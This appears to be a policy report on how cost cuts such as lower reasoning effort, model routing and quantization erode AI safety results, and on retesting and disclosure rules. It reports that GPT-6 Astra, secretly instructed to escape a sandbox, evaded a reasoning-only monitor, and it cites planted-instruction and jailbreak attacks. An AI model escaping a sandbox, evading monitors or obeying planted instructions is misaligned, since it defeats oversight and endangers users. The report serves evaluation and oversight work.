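Suppose that an effort cut lowers the refusal rate for harmful requests, r, from 60% to 40%, and the success rate on those the model attempts, s, from 50% to 30%. The share of harmful requests that end in harm falls from 20% to 18%, so the model looks slightly safer even though it now attempts 50% more of them. Anyone whose harmful request is easy enough for the weaker model is now more likely to get help.

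Lower reasoning effort can reduce harm by making a model less capable. In *When Coding Agents Get Arms*, Sun and Zhang (2026) had GPT-6 Astra control a robot arm in 36 simulated tasks with unsafe outcomes. The model reached the unsafe outcome 72% of the time at low effort, 75% at medium and 94% at high. It never refused, so low effort was safer only because the model failed more often. On the tasks where the user deliberately asked for harm, the rate rose from 50% at low effort to 100% at high, although there were only eight such tasks.

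Finding security flaws also gets harder with less reasoning, though not with every reduction in effort. In *SWE-Test* (2026), when the model GLM-5.1 received feedback on its attempts, it passed 25.0% of tests at low effort, 28.3% at medium and 38.3% at high. Without feedback, it did slightly better at low effort than at medium.

Shorter reasoning can make a model refuse more or fewer requests, depending on the model. Fewer refusals can be partly welcome, because some refused requests are harmless. Ri and colleagues found that gpt-oss-20b refused 44.9% of harmless requests that looked dangerous. When they shortened its reasoning, it refused fewer of these but also complied with more harmful requests.

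Models can also make more errors in honest work when they reason less. In *Medmarks* (2026), both gpt-oss models performed better on medical tests at high effort than at medium. On a set of hard coding tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored about 11.5% at low effort and 30.9% at maximum, according to Anthropic's system card, as cited by Digital Applied (2026). GPT-5.5 scored around 5% to 6% on the same tasks at every effort level. In *BiasTrace*, gpt-oss-120b gave more biased answers at low effort than at medium.

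These mistakes can hurt people who never ask for anything dangerous, such as a patient given poor advice. But more reasoning is not always safer. In *RT-Safe* (2026), models steered through an environment that kept moving while they reasoned. The collision count for OpenAI's Sol was 36.8 at low effort, 28.2 at medium and 31.5 at a higher setting.

Shorter reasoning may also leave a monitor less to read. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) suggests that the risk that the model evades such monitoring may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

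### The missing test

Nearly all the refusal results come from open models running without the classifiers that large providers add to their own models. There is little evidence on current commercial models. In *Climbing the Hill* (2026), an attacking model planted malicious instructions in material that GPT-5.6 Terra read. A single attempt succeeded 19.4% of the time at low effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. This difference is far smaller than the one for gpt-oss-20b, but resisting planted instructions is a different skill from recognising a user's hidden purpose.

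OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra on conversations where only the context reveals harmful intent, and reports significant gains over earlier models. It runs its jailbreak tests without the production safeguards. This is a sensible way to measure the model itself, but it does not show how much harm would get past the whole system.

External safeguards might make up for some of the lost reasoning. Suppose a classifier blocks 90% of harmful answers at every effort setting. For gpt-oss-20b on the scattered fragments, harmful answers would then reach the user in 4% of cases at medium effort and 9.3% at low. Both rates are much lower than without the classifier, but lowering the effort would still more than double the rate. If the classifier reads only the neutral final question, it may also miss the hidden purpose that the model misses.

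To measure this, researchers would need to test a frontier model at several effort settings, with its safeguards on and then off. They would need to include openly harmful requests, requests that disguise their harmful intent, and harmless requests that look suspicious, and count refusals, harmful requests carried out and honest mistakes separately. None of the studies above did this. A provider could do it most easily, because it controls both the effort setting and the safeguards.

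## What happens to safety when requests go to cheaper models?

A provider can save money by sending more requests to a cheap model, without changing any model's weights or reasoning effort. If the cheap model refuses harmful requests less reliably, the service becomes less safe, even though each model behaves as it did when its developer tested it. How much safety is lost depends on where the router sends harmful requests. Many of these look simple, so they may go to the cheap model more often than other requests do. But a provider can also make its service safer by routing risky requests to a model that handles them more safely.

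### How a router decides

A router usually chooses a model before any model has answered, so it has to predict from the request alone how well each one would do. Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, describe the goal as finding the routing rule R that maximizes

λQ(R) − C(R).

Q is the quality of the answers, C is their cost, and λ is the weight the provider gives to quality. Safety counts only if the provider's measure of quality includes it.

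RouteLLM, an open-source system that Kassem and colleagues tested, chooses between a strong model and a weak one. It learned from 120,000 synthetic examples and 80,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. For each request, it estimates the probability that the strong model would give the better answer, and it uses the strong model if that probability is above a threshold.

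Raising the threshold saves money by sending fewer requests to the strong model, and a small change can have a large effect. In one test, raising it from 0.6 to 0.8 cut the share of mathematics questions that went to the strong model from 100% to 0%. A provider could therefore downgrade a whole category of requests by changing only the threshold.

High demand and usage limits can override the router's prediction. The technology site Beebom saw Google's Gemini app use its "Thinking" model instead of the Pro model because demand for Pro was high. When GPT-5 launched, ChatGPT switched users to a mini model once they reached their usage limit. Someone who spends hours rewording a harmful request is more likely to reach a usage limit than an evaluator who sends a few prompts from a new account.

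### The GPT-5 router

Before GPT-5, ChatGPT users chose from a list of models that Fortune (2025) described as hard to decipher. In August 2025, OpenAI introduced a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router to choose between them. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router's choice depends on the type and complexity of the conversation, whether the task needs tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included users' preferences, their decisions to switch models, and whether answers were correct, but an unsafe answer can still do well on all of these.

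This router broke at launch. In a post that Willison (2025) reproduced on August 8, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that it had been out of service for "a chunk of the day". He promised to adjust how the router chose between models and to make clearer which model was answering.

A month later, OpenAI announced a different use for the router in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). It planned to send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. It said its reasoning models followed safety guidelines more consistently in tests and were harder to manipulate.

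### How products choose a model now

In December 2025, OpenAI stopped automatically sending difficult questions to a reasoning model for ChatGPT users on the free and low-cost Go plans. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* reports that these users got GPT-5.2 Instant by default. They could still turn on reasoning themselves. According to Analytics Insight, the old router had also sent sensitive prompts to the reasoning model, so the change's effect on safety depended on how well GPT-5.2 Instant handled them.

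In September 2026, OpenAI also ended automatic switching to reasoning for Plus and Pro subscribers, except when ChatGPT switches for safety. By late October, the model a user got depended mostly on their plan and the thinking level they chose. Paying customers got GPT-6 Sol at most levels. For free users, OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list GPT-6 Luna from October 8, but *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, a help page updated later that month, lists GPT-5.6 Luna, so free users could not be sure from these pages which model was answering.

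ChatGPT still switches models automatically when users reach a usage limit. When subscribers to the $200 Pro plan use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro, ChatGPT moves them to GPT-5.6 Thinking at medium effort.

Google has moved towards choosing the model automatically. In November 2025, it began sending the hardest questions in AI Mode, part of its search engine, to Gemini 3 Pro, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025). In October 2026, it put free users of the Gemini app on an "Auto" setting, as Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*.

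*DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (The AI Downside, 2026) describes an announcement by DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, that from September 14 it would send all requests for V4 Pro to the smaller V4.1 Flash and charge Flash's lower price. DeepSeek said that Flash did better than V4 Pro in the company's own tests. But customers who had tested V4 Pro for safety would now be using a model they had never tested, without having changed their code.

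### Calculating the harm rate of the whole service

Suppose a router sends a share wᵢ of all harmful requests to model i, and the model fails to handle a share fᵢ of them safely. The harm rate of the whole service is

H = Σᵢ wᵢ × fᵢ.

For example, a strong model might fail on 1% of harmful requests and a cheap one on 8%. The cheap model gets 70% of all traffic but 90% of the harmful requests, because they look simple. The harm rate is then

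0.1 × 1% + 0.9 × 8% = 7.3%.

An evaluator who weighted the rates by share of total traffic would calculate 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 8% = 5.9%, while one who tested only the strong model would report 1%.

The harm rate can also rise when no model changes. If the cheap model had previously received half of the harmful requests, the rate would have been 4.5%. A new threshold that increased its share to 90% would raise the rate to 7.3%, even though both models would still pass every test they had passed before.

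Each fᵢ has to be measured on the kind of requests the router sends to that model. Suppose the cheap model gets the openly dangerous requests, which are easy to recognise, and fails on 4% of them, while the strong model gets the well-disguised ones and fails on 5%. The overall failure rate is then 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 4% = 4.1%, although testing both models on the same mixed set of questions might have given 7.3%.

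OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 focuses on the main fast model and the main reasoning model, and puts results for the others in an appendix. These results help estimate each model's failure rate, but the service's harm rate also depends on the router. The most direct way to measure that harm rate is to send harmful test requests through the complete service with the router on. Outsiders would need many requests to do this, because mixed traffic makes a change in one model's share harder to detect.

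### Where routers send harmful requests

Kassem and colleagues tested where five routers send 50 openly harmful prompts from the AdvBench collection. Three of the routers were versions of RouteLLM that estimate the win probability in different ways. The other two were commercial routers from Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service, one for Meta's models and one for Anthropic's. The table also shows where the routers sent simple arithmetic problems, most of which a weak model can solve.

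| Router | Simple arithmetic sent to the strong model | Harmful prompts sent to the strong model |
|---|---|---|
| RouteLLM, matrix factorization | 100% | 4% |
| RouteLLM, BERT classifier | 98% | 8% |
| RouteLLM, language model | 100% | 48% |
| Bedrock, Meta models | 70% | 69.3% |
| Bedrock, Anthropic models | 64% | 10% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Four of the five routers sent most of the harmful prompts to the weaker model. One of the four sent 48% to the strong model, which can't be distinguished from an even split with only 50 prompts, but the other three sent 4%, 8% and 10%, which are far too low to be chance. The RouteLLM versions seemed to choose by topic rather than difficulty. They sent one-step sums to the strong model, and two of them sent nearly all the harmful prompts to the weaker one.

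The main safety test used GPT-4o as the strong model and Mistral 7B as the weak one. Mistral complied with every harmful prompt. GPT-4o refused them all in their plain form, but complied with 60% when the researchers reworded them persuasively. The matrix factorization router sent 4% of prompts to GPT-4o and 96% to Mistral, so its harm rate on the plain prompts would have been 96%. Choosing between the models at random would have given 50%, and using only GPT-4o would have given 0%.

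Both models are out of date, and Mistral 7B was unusually easy to misuse. A current service with a better-trained cheap model should have a far lower harm rate than 96%. The routing pattern may be more persistent, because it probably comes from the router's training data. Of the 48 harmful prompts that went to the weak model, 45 closely resembled examples in that data. If the people voting on answers preferred a weak model's help to a strong model's refusal, a router trained on their votes would learn to send harmful requests to the weak model.

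### When the kind of request changes

A provider could instead train a router to predict which model is least likely to give a harmful answer. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, tested this idea using 44 models' answers to 393 harmful requests in seven categories. They trained the router on some categories and tested it on others, since a safety router has to handle kinds of request its developers did not anticipate.

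They compared the router with sending every request to a single model, either the one that was safest on the training categories or the one that turned out to be safest on the test categories. A provider couldn't identify the second model in advance. The table shows the harm rates, with the two-model results averaged over 200 pairs.

| Method | Choosing from 2 models | Choosing from 44 models |
|---|---|---|
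| One model, chosen on the training categories | 23.0% | 11.3% |
| Router | 22.3% | 8.2% |
| One model, chosen with hindsight | 18.7% | 0.0% |

The router compares poorly with the model chosen in hindsight, a comparison that one major routing benchmark uses. It did slightly better than a model the provider could have chosen without hindsight. The improvement was small partly because, in 91% of the two-model tests, the router sent every request to the model the provider would have picked anyway.

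The results also show that testing a service only on familiar kinds of request is misleading. Choosing a model in advance led to a harm rate 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points above that of the hindsight choice when the training and test requests came from the same categories, and 4.5 to 11.3 points above it when the test categories were new. The safest model for known dangers was often not the safest for new ones, so a provider that tunes and tests its router on the same categories may badly underestimate the harm rate.

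A router that chooses a model before an agent starts a task also can't account for attacks the agent meets later. Bhatti and Vaddina also used AgentDojo, a test in which attackers hide instructions in the material that an agent reads. Even a perfect router would have lowered the harm rate by at most two points, because it had to choose a model before the hidden instructions arrived and because the models already resisted most of these attacks. Attackers can also manipulate some routers.

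### Sending risky requests to a safer model

The gain from safety routing can be large when one model is much better at handling a known danger. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares an updated GPT-5 with the August 15 version on more than 1,000 difficult mental health conversations. The new version responded as OpenAI wanted 92% of the time, and the old one 27%. On conversations about self-harm and suicide, the rates were 91% and 77%. OpenAI wrote the standards, scored the answers automatically and chose unusually hard cases, so the difference in ordinary conversations is probably smaller. But both versions were called GPT-5, and a router that picked the older one would have given vulnerable people worse responses.

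In the earlier example, suppose the provider adds a detector that recognises 80% of harmful requests and sends them to the strong model. If all other requests go to the cheap model, the harm rate falls from 7.3% to 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 8% = 2.4%. That is more than twice the strong model's rate of 1%, but this routing costs much less than using the strong model for everything.

The extra cost is low because the dangerous cases are rare. OpenAI estimated that 0.05% of messages contained signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. A detector that caught 90% of these and wrongly flagged 1% of other messages would send only about 1% of traffic to the more expensive model. Only about one in 23 flagged messages would be a real case. The provider could easily afford the false alarms, but they might irritate users who had chosen another model.

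A weaker model is sometimes safer, because someone trying to make a weapon should get as little competent help as possible. Anthropic sends biology requests flagged on Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 5 because Opus 5 has less knowledge that would help a malicious user. Someone in distress, however, needs good judgment from the model, so a provider that used one fallback model for both kinds of request could make one of these dangers worse.

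### Telling users about the switch

The Decoder reported that OpenAI began testing its safety routing in September 2025 without notifying users when they were switched to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system switched models one message at a time and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked. Someone who had chosen GPT-4o had no particular reason to ask, though there is a case for discretion, because a notice that the software has detected signs of distress could upset the person reading it.

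OpenAI also moved some users of Codex, its programming tool, to another model after cybersecurity checks, before it had notices in place to tell them. *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, quotes the company's plan to add these notices. By contrast, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that when a flagged request falls back to a less capable model, the user sees a notice and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. Users can turn switching off, and a flagged request then pauses the conversation instead.

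As with Fable 5, a visible switch helps honest users and evaluators, but also people who probe the safeguard for weaknesses.

If every answer carried a label naming the model that produced it, an evaluator could check whether the provider had changed the router's threshold. One label wouldn't be enough, but the evaluator could send the same harmful test prompts each month and count how many went to each model. A rise in the cheaper model's share would reveal the change even if that month's refusals happened to look normal.

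## When does a safety evaluation stop applying to the model in service?

A safety evaluation describes a particular setup, and it stops being good evidence once the provider changes a part of that setup that the result depends on. A label on every answer would show which model wrote it, but not whether that model still behaves as it did when its developer tested it. If a developer found a model too weak to help build a weapon, that finding will usually still hold after the provider makes changes to cut costs. Findings about refusals, safeguards and mistakes in legitimate tasks often won't, and developers' rules trigger retesting more slowly for these losses than for gains in capability.

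### What does a system card certify?

Each score in a system card describes how a specific version of a model, with specific settings and safeguards, did on a specific test. The score still applies to the served model if the weights, numerical precision, software, system prompt, reasoning effort and safeguards stay the same, or if any change to them makes no difference on that test. The scoring has to stay the same too. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) warns that OpenAI's policies, graders and test questions change over time, so readers generally should not compare scores from different cards.

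One card can cover several setups, none of them exactly what a customer gets. For tests of dangerous capability, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its rules for severe risks, calls for the most capable settings and a version of the model that almost never refuses. OpenAI runs its harmful-content and jailbreak tests without the production safeguards. It obtained several of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra at maximum reasoning effort. An ordinary ChatGPT user gets the usual refusals, the production classifiers and often a lower effort setting.

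A model's setup can greatly affect how safely it acts. OpenAI tested its models on office tasks with and without its confirmation policy, a set of instructions on when to ask the user before acting. GPT-5.6 Sol caused a harmful outcome, such as an unauthorized payment or a data leak, 18.8% of the time without the policy and 8.0% with it. For GPT-6 Astra, the rates were 3.4% and 3.0%. A provider that dropped these instructions to shorten the system prompt would more than double Sol's rate but barely change Astra's. OpenAI made the tasks deliberately difficult, so these rates should be lower in ordinary use.

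### Which results survive a downgrade?

An upper bound on dangerous capability is the safest evaluation result to apply to a downgraded model. If the full model can't carry out a serious cyberattack even when it runs at its highest effort and doesn't refuse, a 4-bit copy at low effort probably can't either.

This reasoning works only if the developer measured something close to the model's best performance. OpenAI describes its capability results as a lower bound, because better prompts, tools or further training might draw out more. Refusals can also make a model look weaker than it is. On 60 questions about the practical know-how needed to make biological weapons, GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, against an expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, the score rose to 90%, and only this higher figure is a plausible upper bound. A downgraded copy that refused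 less often could score well above 63.3% with no added knowledge.

Such bounds are most reassuring for models that developers consider too weak to do severe harm. OpenAI treats all three GPT-5.6 models as High capability in both cybersecurity and biology, and rates GPT-6 Astra at the next level, Critical, in cybersecurity. The safety of these models depends on refusals, classifiers and monitoring. Even if a capability result still holds after a downgrade, it doesn't show that these safeguards still work.

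The studies of small models found that refusal rates can move in either direction after quantization. Safeguards outside the model can also depend on it. GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra run with activation classifiers, which read the model's internal values as it writes and can stop an unsafe answer. Rounding the weights changes those values, so a classifier tuned on the original model might become less accurate. The effort setting affects how well monitors that read a model's reasoning work. OpenAI secretly instructed GPT-6 Astra to break out of a sandbox, a restricted software environment, during ordinary coding tasks. Astra evaded a monitor that had access only to its reasoning, especially at lower effort, but never evaded one that had access to everything it did.

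A provider might also cut the safeguards around a model. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost where it applies. If a provider reduced such monitoring to save money, tests of the model alone would give the same scores as before.

Results on honest work are the most likely to get worse, because they measure the skills that a capability cut removes. In OpenAI's tests of whether coding models overwrite a user's files, the larger models generally did better than GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna on complex tasks. OpenAI had tested and deployed earlier models with extra cautious prompts to prevent this, so their file-safety scores depended on the prompt too.

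### What do recent cards record?

The GPT-5.6 card is unusually helpful about reasoning effort because, for many tests, it shows a curve across effort levels instead of a single score. A customer can therefore estimate how much worse the model would do at a lower setting. Other safety results, including those for resistance to instructions planted in tool output, still come as one number per model. In the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra cards, the sections on harmful content and jailbreaks do not give the model's numerical precision.

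OpenAI takes its comparison scores for older models from their latest versions, and notes that these may differ from the scores it published at launch. This is a fair way to compare two models customers can use today. But if GPT-5.5 had become slightly less safe since its release, GPT-5.6 could match the current GPT-5.5 and still be less safe than the version of GPT-5.5 that OpenAI originally tested.

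The GPT-6 Astra card has a dated change log, which makes corrections easy to find. On September 22, 2026, OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the test. The same day, it added an appendix on GPT-6 Sol and Luna. Three days later, it announced that it had fixed the image-encoding bug in those two models, but the log's September entries do not mention the bug. The bug may not have affected any safety score, but someone who relied on the card would not know to check whether it had.

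### What makes a developer test again?

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed that threshold's risks in a safeguards report. Examples include new frontier models, substantially more capable agents, and smaller updates with unexpectedly large gains in capability.

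OpenAI's examples go beyond changes in capability to include a significant change in deployment conditions that makes an existing report "no longer reasonably applicable". A large cut in reasoning effort could qualify. But the changes OpenAI lists, such as releasing the weights or adding major features, all let users do more with the model, and someone at the company would have to recognise that a cost-cutting change had undermined the report.

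Under a footnote on quantization, quantized copies of a model that did not reach the High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures unless OpenAI has reason to expect a significant gain in capability. That makes sense for capability, but it doesn't address the possibility that a copy will refuse harmful requests less often than the original. The footnote does not exempt copies of a High model such as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it does not require OpenAI to retest them either.

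In the framework, OpenAI also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they are not working as expected. The review starts only once there is such evidence, and people may not be looking for it after a silent change. These triggers may change, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework. OpenAI (2026) published a separate document in May that covers its legal duties.

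Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on all its publicly deployed models every three to six months. It publishes an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model or finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The policy addresses weakened safeguards more directly than OpenAI's does, although they do not trigger an extra analysis. Anthropic commits to report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, even temporary ones, and to make a strong attempt to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk. It also promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as robust as they are now.

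However, those reports generally come after the fact. A Risk Report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next one may follow six months later. If Anthropic weakened a safeguard just after one report's cutoff date, the public might not learn of it for about seven months.

The two policies therefore cover weakened safeguards, but their firmest triggers for a new test are gains in capability. Both deal only with catastrophic or severe harm, so neither would require a new test if a model started giving worse medical advice or deleting more of its users' files.

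### How many prompts does a retest need?

The number depends mainly on how rare the failure is and how small a change the tester wants to detect. If p₁ is the old rate, p₂ the new rate and p̄ their average, a tester who sends separate sets of prompts to the two versions needs about this many for each:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power. To detect a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 78%, the tester needs about 145 prompts per version. Detecting a rise in harmful answers from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 prompts per version, and detecting the tenfold rise in the earlier example, from 1 to 10 in every 100,000 answers, takes roughly 100,000.

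Providers can run tests on this scale because they have enough user traffic. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations, had the new model rewrite the last reply, and used software to label the results. The share of replies with prohibited sexual content was 0.07%, up from 0.05% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI tested each category at the 10% significance level, so by the same kind of calculation, it would need about 185,000 conversations per model for an 80% chance of detecting a rise that small.

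OpenAI did not correct for the number of categories it tested, so up to about one category in ten would have raised a false alarm even if nothing had changed. This is sensible for a safety check, because a false alarm only leads to another test. OpenAI judged that the increase did not materially change the model's overall risk. That judgment depends on how much harm is acceptable, which a significance test can't determine.

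A tester can often manage with fewer prompts by sending the same ones to both versions. Only the prompts on which the verdict changes then matter. If b prompts change from safe to harmful and c change from harmful to safe, McNemar's test uses

(b − c)² / (b + c),

and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. In Kaya's 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B, 68 verdicts changed towards harm and 33 away from it, which gives 35²/101 = 12.1.

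If a share s of verdicts flip and the net change is d, the number of prompts needed is

n = [1.96 × √s + 0.84 × √(s − d²)]² / d².

Suppose the refusal rate falls from 90% to 78% because the new version stops refusing 13% of the prompts and starts refusing another 1%. Then s is 0.14 and d is 0.12, so the tester needs only 74 prompts, each sent to both versions. Pairing helps less when many verdicts flip at random. Pairing also requires the provider to keep the old version, or at least its answers to the test prompts.

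### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

A small test can miss a serious drop in refusals. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful prompts to both the old and new versions of a model, and refusals fall from 90 to 84. The difference is not statistically significant, but the 95% confidence interval runs from a rise of 3 percentage points to a fall of 15. The result therefore doesn't show that the new version is as safe as the old one.

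OpenAI describes small declines on its image safety tests for GPT-5.6 as not statistically significant. A reader would need the confidence intervals to know how large a decline those tests could have missed. The GPT-6 Astra card does include intervals for one set of jailbreak tests.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on the new version. The tester decides beforehand on a margin, the largest change that would not matter, and passes the new version only if the confidence interval lies entirely within it. Testers usually use a 90% interval, which limits the risk of wrongly passing a version to 5%. For n prompts sent to both versions, it is approximately

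(b − c)/n ± 1.645 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

For Kaya's 8-bit copy of Qwen2.5 3B, with b about 29, c about 25 and n = 562, the interval runs from −1.4 to 2.9 percentage points. The copy would pass with a margin of 3 points but not 2, so a provider that chose the margin after seeing this result could decide whether the copy passed.

Ruling out a smaller drop in the refusal rate takes more prompts. If the rate is really unchanged at 90%, a tester needs about 450 separate prompts per version for an 80% chance of ruling out a drop of more than 5 percentage points, and about 2,800 for a drop of more than 2 points.

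Small losses can also add up. If each of 12 updates lowered the refusal rate by one point, the rate would fall from 90% to 78%. A test with 145 prompts per version would flag any one of these updates only about 6% of the time, barely more often than if nothing had changed. To catch the cumulative drop, the provider should compare every update with the version it originally tested for safety, not just with the previous update.

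### Matching the test to the change

A provider could choose which safety tests to repeat based on the type of change, because repeating every test after every change would waste effort on changes that don't affect the model's answers.

| Change | What to test | What can carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Caching, exact speculative decoding or load balancing | Whether tokens or log probabilities match the old setup | All results, if they match |
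| New chips, kernels or compiler | The same comparison, plus about 150 harmful requests | Most results, if neither test finds a problem |
| Lower precision | Refusals, jailbreaks, harmless requests that look harmful, activation classifiers, honest work | Upper bounds on dangerous capability |
| Lower effort or a shorter system prompt | Hidden harm, tool use, reasoning monitors, honest work | Upper bounds on dangerous capability |
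| New router threshold | Harmful requests sent through the whole service | Each model's own results, if it still gets similar requests |
| Weaker classifier or monitor | Attacks with the production safeguards on | Tests of the model alone |
| New weights or a different model | Everything | Nothing without new evidence |

The main objection to more testing is that it would delay urgent fixes and leave less time for careful work. Anthropic's experience supports the second concern. In 2024, it finished one round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. According to Anthropic (2026), the extra time improved the results, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, having found that the shorter interval made teams favour frequent evaluations over more comprehensive ones.

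A full safety evaluation can take too much computing to repeat after every update. OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 GPUs running for a year, searching for jailbreaks that would work broadly against GPT-5.6. No company would repeat that search because it had changed a compiler. But a smaller check of 2,300 answers, at 1,000 tokens each, requires only 2.3 million tokens, and software can do most of the grading. OpenAI already replays jailbreaks from earlier testing against new models. This can reveal that a known weakness has returned, but it may miss a new one created by rounding. A provider that lowers precision should therefore also search for new attacks.

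Urgent fixes need an exception. If Anthropic had delayed its September 2025 routing fix for a week of safety tests, its users would have had another week of bad answers. A fix like that returns the service to a setup the company has already tested, so a quick comparison of outputs should be enough. If an urgent fix creates a new setup, the provider could release it gradually, run the short tests during the rollout, complete the rest within days, and revert if the results are bad. Lowering precision to save money is not urgent, so the provider can wait for the test results first.

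## What must a provider disclose today when it changes a model?

No law in force in December 2026 requires a provider to announce every change to a model it serves. AI-specific laws mostly require developers to report severe risks to regulators, so they don't cover most changes made to cut costs. Consumer law gives ordinary users a stronger claim to be notified, at least in Europe. Companies that buy AI for their work rely largely on their contracts, which cover when a provider will retire a model more fully than how well the model will work until then.

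### The EU's rules for large models

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models, which it presumes to carry "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to its *General FAQ*, the European Commission enforces these duties with fines from August 2, 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 into compliance.

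The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) mention quantization. They treat everything a developer does to its own model after the main training run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. A 4-bit quantized copy made by the developer is therefore not a new model, but the developer must keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing systemic risks.

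The European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) sets out what providers disclose when they change a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, while Meta refused. Signatories update their documentation for new versions of a model and pass the relevant parts to companies that build on it. These cover details such as architecture, parameters, inputs and outputs. A copy quantized to 4 bits has the same architecture and number of weights as the original, so the documentation could stay accurate without revealing the change. An app maker who suspected quantization could ask the signatory, which would normally have 14 days to answer if the app maker needed the information to understand the model's limitations and the information was not a trade secret.

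The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the stricter commitments for models with systemic risk. Before release, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the developer must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing the change. The AI Office normally receives the updated report within five business days of the report's approval.

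A quantized copy that refused fewer requests for help with weapons could trigger this duty, because a material change in a model's "propensities" is one of the grounds for an update. But the Code's examples of such changes are further training, additional tools and more computing per answer. These all tend to make a model more capable, so they give developers little guidance on changes made to cut costs.

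The Code also relaxes some duties for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one the developer has already assessed. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier one on light benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. A quantized copy will usually pass that test. The developer must also be unaware of any difference between the two models, including in safety mitigations, that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A developer that never measured refusals might say it knew of none, though published results on 4-bit copies make that claim harder to defend.

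Routers are less clearly covered, because this part of the Code applies to models rather than complete systems. Still, a material change in how a model is built into AI systems is one of the listed grounds for an update, and signatories that run their own products must monitor their models inside them. A large shift of traffic to a cheaper model might therefore be grounds for an update. Users would not necessarily hear about it, because signatories publish summaries of their reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

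### Hosts and makers of high-risk systems

A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third as much computing as the original training. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), this threshold never applies to the original developer.

Quantization comes nowhere near it. Suppose that training a model with 70 billion weights took 10²⁵ operations, so the threshold is about 3.3 × 10²⁴. Running 262,144 tokens of calibration text through the model takes roughly

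2 × 70 × 10⁹ × 262,144 ≈ 3.7 × 10¹⁶ operations,

or about one ninety-millionth of the threshold. Some methods need more work than this, but a host could quantize the model thousands of times without becoming its provider under the Act. The hosts that have most reason to quantize open models quietly therefore have the fewest duties to report it.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The maker needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the maker did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. Switching to a quantized model could qualify if it made the rankings less accurate. The maker could avoid a new assessment by including several precisions or effort levels in the first one.

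These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, postponed them to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, as The National Law Review reported in July 2026. Once they apply, they will fall mainly on the company that makes the hiring software, which may not know that its supplier has changed the model.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025). Under its main rule on model changes, a developer must publish a transparency report before it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

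New York's RAISE Act has a similar rule, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The act (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so it does not cover a host that only quantizes other companies' models or routes requests to them.

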